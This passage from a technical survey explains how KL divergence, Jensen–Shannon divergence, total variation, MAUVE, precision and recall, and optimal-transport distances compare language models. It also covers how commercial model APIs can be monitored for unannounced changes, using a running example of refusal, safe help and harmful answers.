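The two directions can even disagree about which of two models is closer to the reference, as in this invented case:

| | Refuses | Helps safely | Writes gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
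| Model G | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model H | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Model G has almost stopped helping, so half of the reference's answers are now very unlikely and the forward KL is high. Model H still refuses some requests and helps with others, but a third of its answers are gibberish, which raises the reverse KL. The forward KL is therefore more useful for detecting lost behavior, and the reverse KL for detecting new behavior.

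### Infinite values and bounded alternatives

If Q gives zero probability to an answer that P can produce, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is infinite and so is KL(P ‖ Q), no matter how rarely P produces that answer. Suppose a developer changes the reference model of the running example so that it refuses 70% of the time, helps safely 30% of the time and never answers harmfully. The forward KL from the old model to the new one is infinite because the old model gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time, while the reverse KL is only 0.005.

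Softmax gives every token some probability, so exact zeros usually come from the sampling settings. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, a top-p of 0.95 removes the denial, which had a probability of 1.9%. The KL from the full distribution to the truncated one is then infinite, although the model has not changed, while the KL in the other direction is 0.019. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that the forward KL will probably give any model with such settings an infinitely bad score, even though truncation often improves the text. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing the untruncated probabilities, but users of the truncated model never sample from that distribution.

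The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

M gives every answer at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no log ratio exceeds ln 2, and the divergence stays between 0 and about 0.69 nats. It is also symmetric. For the developer's change above, the divergence is 0.0017.

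Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, and lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the event with the largest difference is a refusal, with a probability of 70% in one model and 40% in the other, total variation is 0.3. Total variation also limits the difference that any pass/fail test can find. If it is 0.01 on a prompt, a judge that sees only the answers will find failure rates within one percentage point of each other, aside from sampling error.

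All four values for the running example put model A much further from the reference than model B, although only model B gives more harmful answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL from reference to model | 0.185 | 0.0047 |
| KL from model to reference | 0.194 | 0.0067 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.046 | 0.0014 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.01 |

These values describe three categories of answer. The KL between the distributions over full texts would be at least as large, because grouping answers can lower KL but never raise it. This also applies to methods that compute KL over clusters of texts.

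### Estimating KL by sampling

The sum has far too many terms to compute for real answers. If the token probabilities of both models are available, testers can sample M answers from P, compute ln P(y) − ln Q(y) for each answer y, and average the results. This Monte Carlo estimate is correct on average. However, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports that the estimate has notoriously high variance and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

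For model B, the log ratio of an answer sampled from the reference model is 0 for a refusal, 0.034 for safe help and −1.10 for a harmful answer. A sample of 100 answers with one harmful answer, 30 safe helpful answers and 69 refusals gives a negative estimate of the KL, as do about 30% of all samples of that size. The standard deviation of a single log ratio is 0.080, about 17 times the KL itself. Estimating the KL with a standard error of 10% would take about 29,000 answers for model B, compared with about 970 for model A. Model B needs more answers because its KL is small, which makes it harder to estimate in relative terms, and because it comes almost entirely from rare answers.

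A common fix, which Amini and colleagues trace to Schulman, adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The addition averages zero and makes every term non-negative. It can also make the estimate much less accurate, because Q(y)/P(y) is enormous for an answer that P rarely gives and Q gives often. Amini and colleagues tested this by comparing a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive movie reviews with the same model before that training. They sampled 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The lower average came from numerical instability in computing the ratio.

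### Exact divergences at each token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a classical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what has come before. It relies on the fact that the KL between whole answers is a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over answers from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ Σ KL(P(· | text so far) ‖ Q(· | text so far)) ],

where the sum runs over the positions in the answer, including its end. Plain sampling uses only the log ratio of the token that P happened to pick. Suppose P opens an answer with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, while for Q the figures are 40% and 60%. Plain sampling records 0.56 if the answer starts with "Sorry" and −0.69 if it starts with "Sure". The new estimator records the exact average, 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.18, whichever word comes up. It then does the same at the next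 position, given the word that P picked. Each term is a true KL, so the estimate is never negative. The extra arithmetic is cheap, because both models compute the probabilities of the whole vocabulary anyway. But the two models must share a vocabulary, so the method suits versions of one model better than models from different companies.

In the movie-review test, the new estimator cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one answer per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. Plain sampling would need about twice as many answers for the same precision. The researchers also used each estimator to train 18 models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for positive reviews and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% had used the new estimator.

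Amini and colleagues' token-by-token estimator can have a higher variance than plain sampling, although they offered a proof that it never does. Two of the same researchers and their co-authors showed this a year later in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), using a counterexample with two-letter answers. P produces "ax" or "bx", each half the time. Q produces each of these a quarter of the time and "bz" the other half. The log ratio is ln 2, or 0.69, for both of P's answers, so plain sampling gives the exact KL from a single answer. The token-by-token estimator gives 0.14 after "a" and 1.24 after "b". In plain sampling, differences at the first letter exactly offset differences at the second, but the token-by-token estimator loses this offset because it averages over the first letter.

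Such cases are uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues tested eight comparisons with 512 prompts each, and plain sampling had the lower variance on 1.5% of the prompts. These all came from one pair of Tülu-3 models, where the share was 12.3%. The gains were largest when the two models were similar, which makes the new estimator especially useful for tracking small changes between versions. It was as precise as plain sampling with about 1.3 times as many answers for the Tülu-3 pair, and with 9 to 17 times as many between successive training rounds of a Gemma-2 model. Mixing the two estimators in a proportion fitted to the data reduces the variance a little further and helps on many of the prompts where the new estimator does worse.

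Rounding errors matter most when two distributions are nearly identical. Amos shows that the positive and negative terms in the KL sum then almost cancel, so small errors in the terms can be larger than the result. Adding Q(x) − P(x) to every term makes all the terms non-negative and leaves the total unchanged, since both distributions sum to one. Amos combines this with a more careful calculation of the log ratios. The errors are usually tiny in absolute terms at standard 32-bit precision, but coarser number formats make them worse.

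Sampling separately for every pair of models is laborious when there are many models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) represents each model by the log probabilities it gives to a set of texts and approximates KL from them. The approximation's ranking of model pairs had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from Monte Carlo estimates that used one answer per prompt, and 0.83 in a separate test with 24 models. This is accurate enough to map which models resemble each other, but a rank correlation does not show whether the individual KL values are right.

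### People and closed models

No one can look up the probability that a person would give a particular answer. A tester has only a collection of human answers, which permits half of the calculation. The forward KL from people to a model splits into two parts:

KL(people ‖ model) = −(average of ln Q(y) over human answers y) − (entropy of the human answers).

The tester can estimate the first part, the cross-entropy, by having the model score the human answers. The second part, the entropy, measures how varied human answers are. It is unknown but the same for every model, so the tester can rank models by their distance from people without knowing how large each distance is. For example, if the best model's cross-entropy is 80 nats, it matches people perfectly if the human entropy is also 80, but it is 40 nats away if the entropy is 40.

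The reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are even harder to compute, because they require the human probabilities. A tester could train a second language model on the human answers and use its probabilities instead. Pimentel and colleagues call this somewhat circular, since language models are already meant to estimate the distribution of human text. They add that typical evaluation sets, with one to ten thousand sentences, are too small to train a good substitute.

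Closed models raise a different difficulty because the company does not reveal their probabilities. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), which studies how to check that a provider serves the model it advertises, commercial services return only the generated text. Some do return log probabilities for the tokens they generate, but a KL estimate also needs the probability that one model gives to an answer written by the other. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that such services do not score text supplied by the customer. In that study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned probabilities for the most likely first tokens, while the other closed services tested returned nothing usable. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

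Token probabilities would still not be enough for a reasoning model. The probability of its final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and one sampled chain gives only one term of that sum.

### Monitoring a model through its log probabilities

Partial access to log probabilities is still enough for the narrower task of detecting that a model has changed. Companies do not always announce changes, and some are accidents. In 2025, for example, altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor cheap enough to run every hour.

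The monitor sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests a single token and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the provider. These values fluctuate between requests, partly because of the batching that also makes greedy answers vary. The method therefore collects several responses in each of two periods, averages each token's log probability within each period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. It then shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recomputes the difference each time. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

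The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were trained further on 1 to 512 examples, one per step. Others had random noise added to their parameters or some of their parameters removed. The table compares the method with Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. An AUC of 0.5 means a test does no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it separates changed from unchanged models perfectly.

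| | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The method's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its clearest advantage is its lower cost at GPT-4.1's prices. It is also more sensitive to small changes. It detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's parameters, while Model Equality Testing detected removal only when half were gone. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. One LoRA step moved the parameters of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step did.

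Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Coverage is also limited because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

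The method is sensitive to changes that may have little to do with safety. It averages differences in log probabilities, so a token whose probability falls from 0.02% to 0.01% counts as much as one whose probability falls from 50% to 25%. The first token after the prompt "x" also provides no information about how a model handles dangerous requests. New safety training, model compression or a change of chips could each set off an alarm, so the best response to one is to rerun the safety tests.

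*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor services that return only text. It uses prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so that the prompt produces only one of them. The monitor compares the token frequencies before and after by total variation, averaged over five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, close to log probability tracking. Over 23 days it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One matched a provider's public announcement that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. The method works best at temperature zero, a setting that several leading models no longer accept.

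## MAUVE and the comparison of texts by cluster

KL divergence is hard to use for comparing models with people because human probabilities are unknown. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score of the same name, meant to measure how closely a model's writing resembles human writing on open-ended tasks, such as continuing a news article, where there is no single correct text. The score needs only samples of text from the model and from people, not token probabilities, so it also works for closed models that return only text.

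A model can write text that people would not, such as the same sentence over and over, or fail to write text that people would, for example because top-p sampling removes unusual words that people sometimes choose. If P is the distribution of human text and Q that of the model, the first error raises the reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), and the second raises the forward KL, KL(P ‖ Q). Either KL can be infinite, so MAUVE compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does with their midpoint.

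### From two sets of texts to one score

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Collect human texts and model texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 of each.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it as a point in space. The original default is to take these numbers from GPT-2 Large.
3. Group all the points, human and model together, with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The default k is 500.
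4. Count the share of human texts and the share of model texts in each cluster. These two lists of shares now stand in for P and Q.
5. Form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and compute KL(Q ‖ R) and KL(P ‖ R) for each.
6. Plot each pair as a point with coordinates exp(−5 KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−5 KL(P ‖ R)). The exponential turns a divergence of zero into 1 and a very large one into almost 0. The points form the divergence curve.
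7. Take the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two lists of shares are equal and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

The curve contains the measures from the previous section. As λ approaches 1, the mixture becomes almost entirely human text, so KL(Q ‖ R) approaches the reverse KL. As λ approaches 0, KL(P ‖ R) approaches the forward KL. When λ is one half, the average of the two KL values is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

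### An example with three clusters

Suppose that people and a model give advice on sleeping better, and that their texts fall into three clusters:

| | Practical advice | Personal stories | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The model makes both errors, and KL is infinite in both directions. In the mixture, practical advice has a share of 0.6, personal stories 0.4λ and repetitive text 0.4(1 − λ). Practical advice adds nothing to either divergence because its share is the same everywhere. That leaves

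KL(P ‖ R) = 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.4λ) = −0.4 ln λ, and KL(Q ‖ R) = −0.4 ln(1 − λ).

Multiplying by −5 and taking the exponential gives the coordinates (1 − λ)² and λ². Three points on the curve are:

| λ | KL(Q ‖ R) | KL(P ‖ R) | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.555 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.555 | 0.115 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

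The area under the curve is ∫₀¹ (1 − √x)² dx = 1/6. The model's MAUVE score is therefore 0.17, although 60% of the texts on each side are of the same kind. The score is not a percentage of overlap. It depends on the factor of 5 in the sixth step and, as *SOL* (2026) shows, on the numbers of texts and clusters. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that even two samples of the same human text may score below 1.

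In the running example, if each of the three categories forms its own cluster, model A scores about 0.90 against the reference model and model B scores above 0.999. Model B's extra harmful answers are too small a share of the total to change the curve much.

### How well the score agreed with people

The 2021 tests used models that are now outdated. Four sizes of GPT-2 continued web articles, a model called Grover wrote news, and a version of GPT-2 trained further on fiction continued stories. Each task used 5,000 texts. For the web articles, GPT-2 received the first 35 tokens of each article, and the human author's continuation served as the reference.

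Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE reproduced what earlier research had found about ways of sampling from a model. For the largest GPT-2 it did:

| Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.016 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.882 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.940 |

Greedy decoding makes GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly. Earlier studies had rated top-p text above text sampled from the full distribution. MAUVE scores also fell as the texts grew longer, which fits GPT-2's tendency to drift off topic. Generation perplexity, an older measure, tests whether a text is about as predictable to another model as human text is. It wrongly scored greedy text above text sampled from the full distribution.

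The researchers then had 214 crowd workers compare continuations in pairs. The continuations came from eight systems (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods) and from people, and each of the 36 pairings received 90 ratings. The workers' ranking of the eight systems had these rank correlations with the automatic scores:

| Workers' question | MAUVE | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
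| Which text is more human-like? | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| Which is more interesting? | 0.810 | 0.643 |
| Which is more sensible? | 0.857 | 0.738 |

With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.952 means that the two rankings differ by two swaps of adjacent systems. In both swaps, a smaller model with top-p sampling scored higher on MAUVE than a larger model that sampled from the full distribution, but people preferred the larger model.

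*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a longer study two years later, accounted for the variation in MAUVE between runs, which arises because both the sampling and the clustering involve random draws. The researchers moved each system's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whichever combination agreed least with people's judgments. The correlations dropped to 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762. MAUVE still came first on every question, but its lead over generation perplexity shrank to between 0.02 and 0.07, much smaller than in the original figures.

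The longer study also recommends comparing models' MAUVE scores rather than interpreting a score on its own. It found that MAUVE may miss differences between texts shorter than about 256 tokens, which matters for safety tests because many refusals are only a sentence or two long.

### Human-like text and good text

MAUVE scores text by its resemblance to the reference, and a text can resemble human writing without being good. Pillutla and colleagues discuss contrastive search, a method that picks each token by a fixed rule from a few likely candidates. Human raters judged its text better than top-p text, but MAUVE scored it lower. In the researchers' explanation, contrastive search rarely produces the surprising words found in human writing, so it makes the second error while avoiding the first. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that MAUVE scored a method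 called DoubleExp higher than contrastive search on three collections of text, although human raters consistently rejected DoubleExp.

A low score can be hard to interpret. For example, *GEMCo* (2026) compared replies at 325 points in counseling conversations. A model tuned on stand-in counseling data scored 0.907 against the human counselors, and an off-the-shelf model scored 0.254. The off-the-shelf model may have given worse support, or it may have given similar support in a different style. A safety evaluator would have to read the replies to find out which.

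Pillutla and colleagues recommend MAUVE only when the aim is to match both the quality and the diversity of the reference. They call it ill-suited to tasks such as machine translation, where the only goal is to avoid bad outputs. By that standard, it is also ill-suited to measuring harm alone.

### What is lost when clusters replace texts

MAUVE's rationale rests on the divergence curve between two distributions of text, but the software computes the curve between two lists of cluster shares. Pimentel and colleagues show that these can be very different. Their proof takes one step. Each text y belongs to exactly one cluster c, so its probability is the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within it. The log ratio therefore splits in two:

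ln(P(y) / Q(y)) = ln(P(c) / Q(c)) + ln(P(y | c) / Q(y | c)).

When averaged over texts from P, the left side is the KL between the text distributions, the first term on the right is the KL between the cluster shares, and the second term is a KL within clusters, which cannot be negative. The cluster KL is therefore a lower bound on the text KL, and comparing only clusters leaves out the KL within them. The same argument applies to the mixtures on MAUVE's curve. Apart from sampling error, clustering can only make two sets of texts look more alike than they are.

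The remainder can contain the difference that a safety test is meant to detect. Suppose the algorithm puts safe and harmful answers about locks in one cluster, which is plausible because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The reference model and model B then both have 70% of their answers in the refusal cluster and 30% in the lock cluster, so the cluster KL is zero and MAUVE is 1. The whole KL of 0.0047 nats between the two models lies inside the lock cluster, where model B gives three times as many harmful answers as the reference model.

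In theory, a better grouping would solve the problem. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) prove that there is always a way to divide texts into k groups that keeps the error at most proportional to 1/k. However, their proof groups texts by the ratio P(y)/Q(y), which the tester does not know. K-means instead groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings, with no guarantee that the result is close to the ideal grouping.

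Pimentel and colleagues also tested how large the gap is in practice, using GPT-2 and the human ratings from 2021. If cluster shares were a good approximation, the model should tend to give high probabilities to texts in common clusters. The correlation was negative for all four sizes of GPT-2. Yet for every divergence they tried, cluster-based scores agreed better with human raters than scores based on estimated text probabilities did. The reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve. They conclude that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons." One weakness of the comparison is that they estimated text probabilities mainly with 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the four before it.

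In their longer study, Pillutla and colleagues credited MAUVE's success to the embeddings and replied that clustering does not explain it either. They estimated the curve in other ways, for example from each text's nearest neighbors or with a classifier trained to tell human text from model text. With suitable settings, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.95 to 1.0 with the cluster-based ranking. When they dropped the embeddings and used model probabilities directly, the worst-case correlation with human ratings fell from 0.857 to 0.371.

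Both groups found that the choice of divergence matters little for this task. In the longer study, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked the systems exactly as MAUVE did. This removes much of the original argument for the curve. The curve is a sensible way to keep the result finite, but so is adding a small constant to every cluster count, as Pimentel and colleagues did, and then using ordinary KL. However, the evidence comes from a few versions of GPT-2 that differ considerably in quality, so the choice of divergence may still matter for rare harmful answers.

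### Precision and recall

MAUVE combines the two errors in one number. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, report them separately, with two measures borrowed from research on image generation. The support of a distribution is the set of all texts it can produce. In terms of supports, the measures are:

- **Precision** is the probability that a text from the model lies in the support of the reference. It is low if the model writes things the reference never would.
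- **Recall** is the probability that a text from the reference lies in the support of the model. It is low if the model cannot write things the reference would.

The researchers cannot list every text in either support, so they estimate both supports from 4,000 model texts and 4,000 reference texts. They embed the texts with GPT-2 Large and compress the embeddings. They then draw a ball around each reference text that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbor among the other reference texts. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the model texts.

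A demonstration with news articles shows why two numbers are useful. The reference contained articles about world news and sport. One imitation contained only world news, and the other contained world news, sport, business and science in equal parts. If the topics formed perfectly separate regions, the results would be:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| World news only | 100% | 50% |
| All four topics | 50% | 100% |

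The estimated values clearly separated the two imitations, but their MAUVE scores were almost identical because MAUVE is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two sides of a comparison does not change the score. The narrow imitation covers half of the reference's topics, and the reference covers half of the broad imitation's topics. If the topics were perfectly separate, these would be the same comparison with the sides swapped, and the two scores would have to be equal.

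In a safety test, those two errors have different consequences. If the reference is a careful assistant, a model that has lost half of the assistant's behavior may have become less useful, for example because it now refuses requests that the assistant would have helped with. But a model may be dangerous if half of its answers are ones the assistant would never write. A developer would reduce refusals in the first case and delay the release in the second, so a score that cannot distinguish the two errors is of little help.

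### What instruction tuning does to diversity

Le Bronnec and colleagues used the measures to compare pre-trained models, which have only learned to continue text, with chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The models, which included Llama-2, Mistral and Pythia, continued web articles from the first ten words. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their pre-trained counterparts, meaning that their text more reliably resembled the reference but covered less of its range. MAUVE showed no clear difference between the two groups.

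The loss of diversity was partly reversible. In a second task, the models wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies from prompts that included varying numbers of examples. The chat models' recall rose strongly with the first few examples and then leveled off. Low recall on one set of prompts therefore does not prove that a model has lost the ability to write the missing texts. Similarly, a harmful behavior that seems to have disappeared may return when the prompt changes.

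The reference texts can also come from another model. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference on 50 creative-writing prompts, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Almost everything Mistral wrote resembled something from Llama, but Mistral missed about a sixth of Llama's range. With the roles reversed, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. A developer could compare two versions of a model this way and look first at the new version's texts that fall outside every ball.

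### Problems with precision and recall

Exact precision and recall depend only on which outputs are possible, so they ignore how often each output occurs. The reference model in the running example and models A and B can all refuse, help safely and answer harmfully. Comparing outputs only by these categories therefore gives A and B perfect precision and recall, despite the threefold increase in harmful answers. The exact definition is even less informative for full texts, because a model without top-p or a similar cutoff can produce any text and so has 100% recall. The estimates are useful only because samples cluster around the texts a model writes often.

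*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) shows that these estimates fail to show that two identical distributions match and are easily distorted by outliers. An unusual reference text is far from its neighbors, so its ball is very large and may include model texts unlike any reference text. The paper proposes two replacements, density and coverage, but *Position* (2025) finds that every current measure of this kind fails many basic checks.

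Studies also disagree about what recall should show. In the longer MAUVE study, Pillutla and colleagues expected GPT-2's recall to rise as top-p sampling removed fewer tokens, because the text becomes more varied. It fell instead, and they took this as a sign that the measure does not work for text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that raising the temperature often lowers recall, but treats this as a real property of the models. On that view, extra variety counts only if it is plausible under the reference, and a higher temperature adds mostly implausible text. This explanation is reasonable for recall, but it does not explain why precision in the MAUVE study was highest when sampling removed no tokens, where GPT-2's text is known to be worse.

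Both MAUVE and these measures need many texts, so testers usually pool the answers to all prompts, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) does for all three. Pooling can hide a reversal like the one between models C and D. The 2021 MAUVE tests embedded each prompt together with its continuation, so the score can reflect whether an answer fits its question. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) embeds only the responses. Embedding only the responses would give models C and D a perfect score of 1, although they give opposite answers to every prompt.

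## Optimal transport and kernel tests

MAUVE compares the shares of texts in each cluster but ignores how far apart the clusters are. A model whose texts fall just outside the human clusters can score as badly as one whose texts have nothing in common with human texts. Optimal transport accounts for these distances. Kernel tests compare individual texts with one another, so they need no clusters. Testers usually combine these tests with a permutation test to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

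### The cost of moving a distribution

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) defines the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, as the minimum total movement needed to transform one distribution into another. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

Suppose that 20% of people choose each answer to a survey question on a scale from 1 to 5. One model always answers 3 and another always answers 5. The transport distance from people's answers to the first model's is 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 1.2, because all the probability has to move to 3. The distance to the second model's is 0.2 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 2.0, because all the probability has to move to 5.

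| Distance from people | Always answers 3 | Always answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 2 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| KL from model to people | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The difference in means does not detect the first model's lack of variety. Total variation and KL detect it, but they do not depend on the order of the options, so both models score equally badly on them. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects both the lack of variety and the second model's shift to one end of the scale.

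On an ordered scale nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. If F(k) is the share of answers at or below k, the distance is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to survey answers from 1 to 10 and divides the result by 9, the largest possible distance. Here the largest possible distance is 4, so the same step gives 0.3 and 0.5.

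Because the Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answers, it can be small even when a model fails to reproduce the variety in people's answers. If half of the people answer 4, a quarter answer 3 and a quarter answer 5, a model that always answers 3 has a total variation of 0.75 but a normalized Wasserstein distance of only 0.25. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found this effect in practice. The probabilities that models gave to the answer options were concentrated on a single option, usually next to the people's most common answer, and switching from total variation to the Wasserstein distance made them look better by comparison. A tester who cares about lost variety should therefore report total variation as well.

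Refusals, safe help and harmful answers have no natural order, so the tester has to choose a weight for moving probability between each pair. If every move has weight 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, which in the running example is 0.30 for model A and 0.01 for model B. Suppose instead that moves to or from harmful answers have weight c, while moves between refusal and safe help keep weight 1. Model A's distance stays at 0.30, because its share of harmful answers is the same as the reference model's. Model B's distance becomes 0.01c, so model B is further from the reference than model A when c is above 30. A tester can therefore use transport to build the severity of harm into the distance, but has to justify the choice of c.

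### From survey scales to texts

For texts, the usual cost is the distance between two embeddings. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the squared distance to compare human-written and generated biographies. If each set has n texts, every text has a weight of 1/n. A transport plan is an n × n table whose entry π(i, j) is the weight that moves from text i in the first set to text j in the second. Each row and each column must add up to 1/n.

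Finding the cheapest plan is a linear program, and Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, calls its cost prohibitive once the distributions have more than a few hundred entries. Cuturi's solution is to add a term that rewards plans for spreading weight over many pairs of texts. The plan then minimizes

Σ π(i, j) C(i, j) + ε Σ π(i, j) (ln π(i, j) − 1),

where C(i, j) is the cost and ε sets the amount of smoothing. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains the algorithm. It starts with a table of the values exp(−C(i, j)/ε), which are large for cheap moves. It rescales the rows so that each has the right total, then the columns, which upsets the rows slightly, and repeats until both fit. Cuturi reports that this is several orders of magnitude faster than exact methods.

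The smoothing also distorts the result. Suppose two models give the same two answers, each half the time, and moving between the answers costs 1. The exact distance is zero. With ε = 1, however, the smoothed plan moves 27% of the weight to the other answer, for a transport cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the cost falls below 0.0001. Two Sinkhorn distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same ε, and a tester should check the reference model's distance from itself.

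Another shortcut treats each set of embeddings as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that its mean μ and covariance Σ describe completely. With squared distances as costs, the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula:

W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

For two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The first term measures systematic bias, and the second measures a difference in spread. This distance between Gaussians is also called the Fréchet distance, and it underlies the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for generated images. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies it to the values that models and groups of people express.

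The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. On the scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 1 a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and 5 a quarter of the time has the same mean and standard deviation as people whose answers are spread evenly. The Fréchet distance between them is therefore zero, even though the model never answers 2 or 4. The exact Wasserstein distance, with ordinary distances as costs, is 0.4. A small group of harmful answers may also have little effect on the mean and covariance of several thousand texts.

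Slicing avoids the assumption about shape. In one dimension, the optimal plan sorts both sets of numbers and matches them in order. For the sets {4, 1, 6} and {9, 2, 3}, for instance, it matches 1 with 2, 4 with 3 and 6 with 9, for an average distance of 5/3. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the embeddings onto a random direction, which turns each text into one number, and then sorts and matches the numbers in the same way. A difference at right angles to that direction does not show up in the projection, so the method averages the squared distances over many directions.

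### SOL

*SOL*, whose name stands for sliced optimal transport for language, slices twice. Its researchers wanted to avoid representing a text by a single point. A common choice for that point is a transformer's internal state at the last token, which barely reflects changes near the beginning of the text. Averaging the states over all tokens includes the beginning but discards their spread. SOL keeps the state at every token, so each text becomes a cloud of points, and a collection of texts becomes a collection of clouds. The calculation has five steps:

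1. Run each text through a fixed model, by default GPT-2 Large, and save the state at every token.
2. Choose a random direction, project each cloud onto it and sort the resulting numbers. Each text is now a sorted list, which the method treats as a curve so that long and short texts are comparable.
3. Choose a random curve of weights and take the weighted average of each sorted list. Each text is now a single number.
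4. Sort the numbers for the two collections, match them in order and compute the squared Wasserstein distance.
5. Repeat with 1,024 directions and 1,024 weight curves, average the results, take the square root and multiply by the square root of the number of dimensions.

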